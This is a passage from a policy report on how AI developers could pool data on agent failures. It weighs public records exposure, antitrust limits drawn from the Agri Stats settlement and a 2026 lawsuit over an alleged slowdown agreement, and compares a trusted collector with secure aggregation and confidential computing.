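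Having a federal agency collect the data would create a different risk, because anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Trout and colleagues recommend that NIST set up a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's reporting system for pilots. Removing the developers' names might not hide their identities, since only a few companies could have produced a record covering 300 million tasks in a month.

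The Act exempts confidential business information, and the Supreme Court interpreted that exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a newspaper requested figures on food stamp spending at individual shops. Under that ruling, information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. NIST could make developers such a promise, though they might still have to defend the confidentiality of their data in court. State agencies have their own public records laws. A private collector normally isn't subject to public records requests, and a government that receives only totals has no individual records to release.

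### Does antitrust law allow a pool?

American antitrust law doesn't prohibit competitors from exchanging information, but an exchange can be illegal if it harms competition. Courts usually weigh an exchange's harms against its benefits under the "rule of reason". Insurers have a partial exemption under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, but AI developers would have to rely on the design of their pool to keep it legal.

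The DOJ and six states sued Agri Stats, an Indiana company that collected detailed records from competing producers of chicken, pork and turkey and sold them reports comparing their prices, costs and output. The parties proposed a settlement in May 2026 (Federal Register, *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc*, 2026). The government's economist estimated that after producers stopped taking part, prices fell by up to 14.7% for pork and up to 13.6% for turkey. Because of the settlement, these estimates weren't tested at a full trial, but they suggest that a data pool can do serious harm.

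The DOJ names five features that made the exchange dangerous. An AI pool would share some of them.

| Feature | Agri Stats | Pool of AI failure data |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information | Prices, costs and output | Failure counts, but also task counts, which are a measure of output |
| Detail | Figures for individual companies and plants | Totals only |
| Recent data | Often 6 to 13 days old | Needs to be recent, because models change |
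| Reliable data | Audited | Needs audits, because members may hide failures |
| Access for one side only | Not for sale to meat buyers | The same, if only members see the results |

The exposure data may therefore be more sensitive than the failures. If a developer could see that a rival's agents completed 40% fewer tasks last month, it would learn a lot about the rival's sales. Publishing only the group mean and K would avoid this.

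The last row conflicts with the simplest remedy for free-riding, which is to show the results only to contributors. Under the settlement, Agri Stats must sell most of its reports to anybody in the United States, but it may still require meat producers to contribute data before they can buy. An AI pool could adopt a similar compromise by requiring developers to contribute while selling the same results to insurers, customers and researchers. That would prevent developers from free-riding without putting their customers at a disadvantage.

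The settlement also lets Agri Stats share some measures of animals' performance only with contributors, provided the animals are no longer in production. The DOJ says the evidence didn't indicate that this information could harm competition. Failure rates seem more like these measures than like meat prices, although customers do compare AI products on reliability.

The settlement's limits are looser than those in the old health-care guidelines. Most statistics need data from at least three producers, none with more than 70%, and the data must be at least 45 days old on average. New categories in Agri Stats's price reports need at least five producers, none with more than 50% of sales. The company may not list or rank its contributors, but it may tell each one which quarter of the group it falls into. A pool of six developers, the largest with 40% of the tasks, would meet these limits but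 not the old 25% limit. The settlement binds only Agri Stats, so other pools can use its limits as a guide, but meeting them doesn't guarantee legal protection.

More general guidance is currently missing. In late 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on possible new guidance in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), and were still updating the guidance in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)).

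Legal uncertainty already affects AI companies. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often name their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, cites an April 2026 report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully share, even after they had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum about attempts to copy their models. Some of this caution may be convenient for companies that would rather keep their data to themselves.

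### The lawsuit over slowing down AI

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). The alleged agreement took place mainly on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three publicly agreed with his proposals.

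Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company choosing to slow down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

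The case shows how a pool could create legal risk, although it wasn't about sharing data. Developers can calculate a group mean of 10 failures per million tasks without restricting anything. But if they then agreed not to release any agent with a higher rate, they would be limiting what they sell, and customers could sue them on similar grounds. A pool should therefore leave decisions about releases and prices to each developer. An insurer or regulator could still use the pool's results to set its own limit.

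In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another, citing a Supreme Court case about professional engineers, doubted that agencies are allowed to excuse harm to competition because of safety benefits.

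The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't give the number of respondents, so the result is only a rough indication of expert opinion. But agreeing to slow down is legally much riskier than pooling failure counts. If most of these experts saw no need for an exemption even for a slowdown agreement, a well-designed pool probably doesn't need one either. Given the objection about safety benefits, a pool would do better to defend itself by showing that it doesn't reduce competition, or even that it helps customers choose between products, than by arguing that safety is worth some loss of competition.

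Several of the experts favoured the DOJ's "business review letter", which a pool could request now. A company describes its plans, and the department says whether it intends to challenge them. The FTC can also give advisory opinions. A pool could submit its definitions, membership rules and a sample report before collecting any data.

Developers who wait for Congress to pass an antitrust exemption may not get one. Senators have tried to add an AI exemption to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. A pool that only the largest developers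 could join would invite the same criticism.

### A trusted collector or cryptography?

Both approaches can produce the same group mean and K, and both need rules about how many members a total must include. They differ mainly in who can see the individual records.

| | Trusted collector | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees a member's figures | The member and the collector | Only the member |
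| What a hacker or a court order could get from the collector | Every member's record | Totals and masked numbers |
| How to find errors | The collector compares records with billing data | An auditor has to visit each member |
| New analyses | The collector can run them at any time | Members have to submit data again |
| Studying causes | Possible, if members send details | Not possible from the sums |

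A third option is confidential computing, in which a special chip keeps data encrypted while a program works on them. Members can check which program the chip is running before they send anything. The program could examine detailed records and search for errors, but release only approved totals. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20 experts and leaders, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance for AI security and the sharing of incident information second. They were thinking mainly of protecting AI models from theft, but the same chips could process a pool's data. Members would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

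For a first pool, a trusted collector is probably the better choice. Members would still disagree about what counts as a failure or a task, so many early submissions would contain mistakes that could be found only by someone who sees each member's figures. A leak would be embarrassing, but undetected errors would make the results wrong for everyone. The collector could limit the damage from a leak by accepting only counts and exposures, and by deleting each member's figures after checking them. Members would have to keep their own copies for later audits.

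Some large developers may refuse to show their figures to any collector. The pool could let them use secure aggregation while the others report openly, but if only one developer did so, the collector could work out its figures by subtracting the openly reported ones from the total. At least five developers would have to use secure aggregation to meet the old health-care standard.
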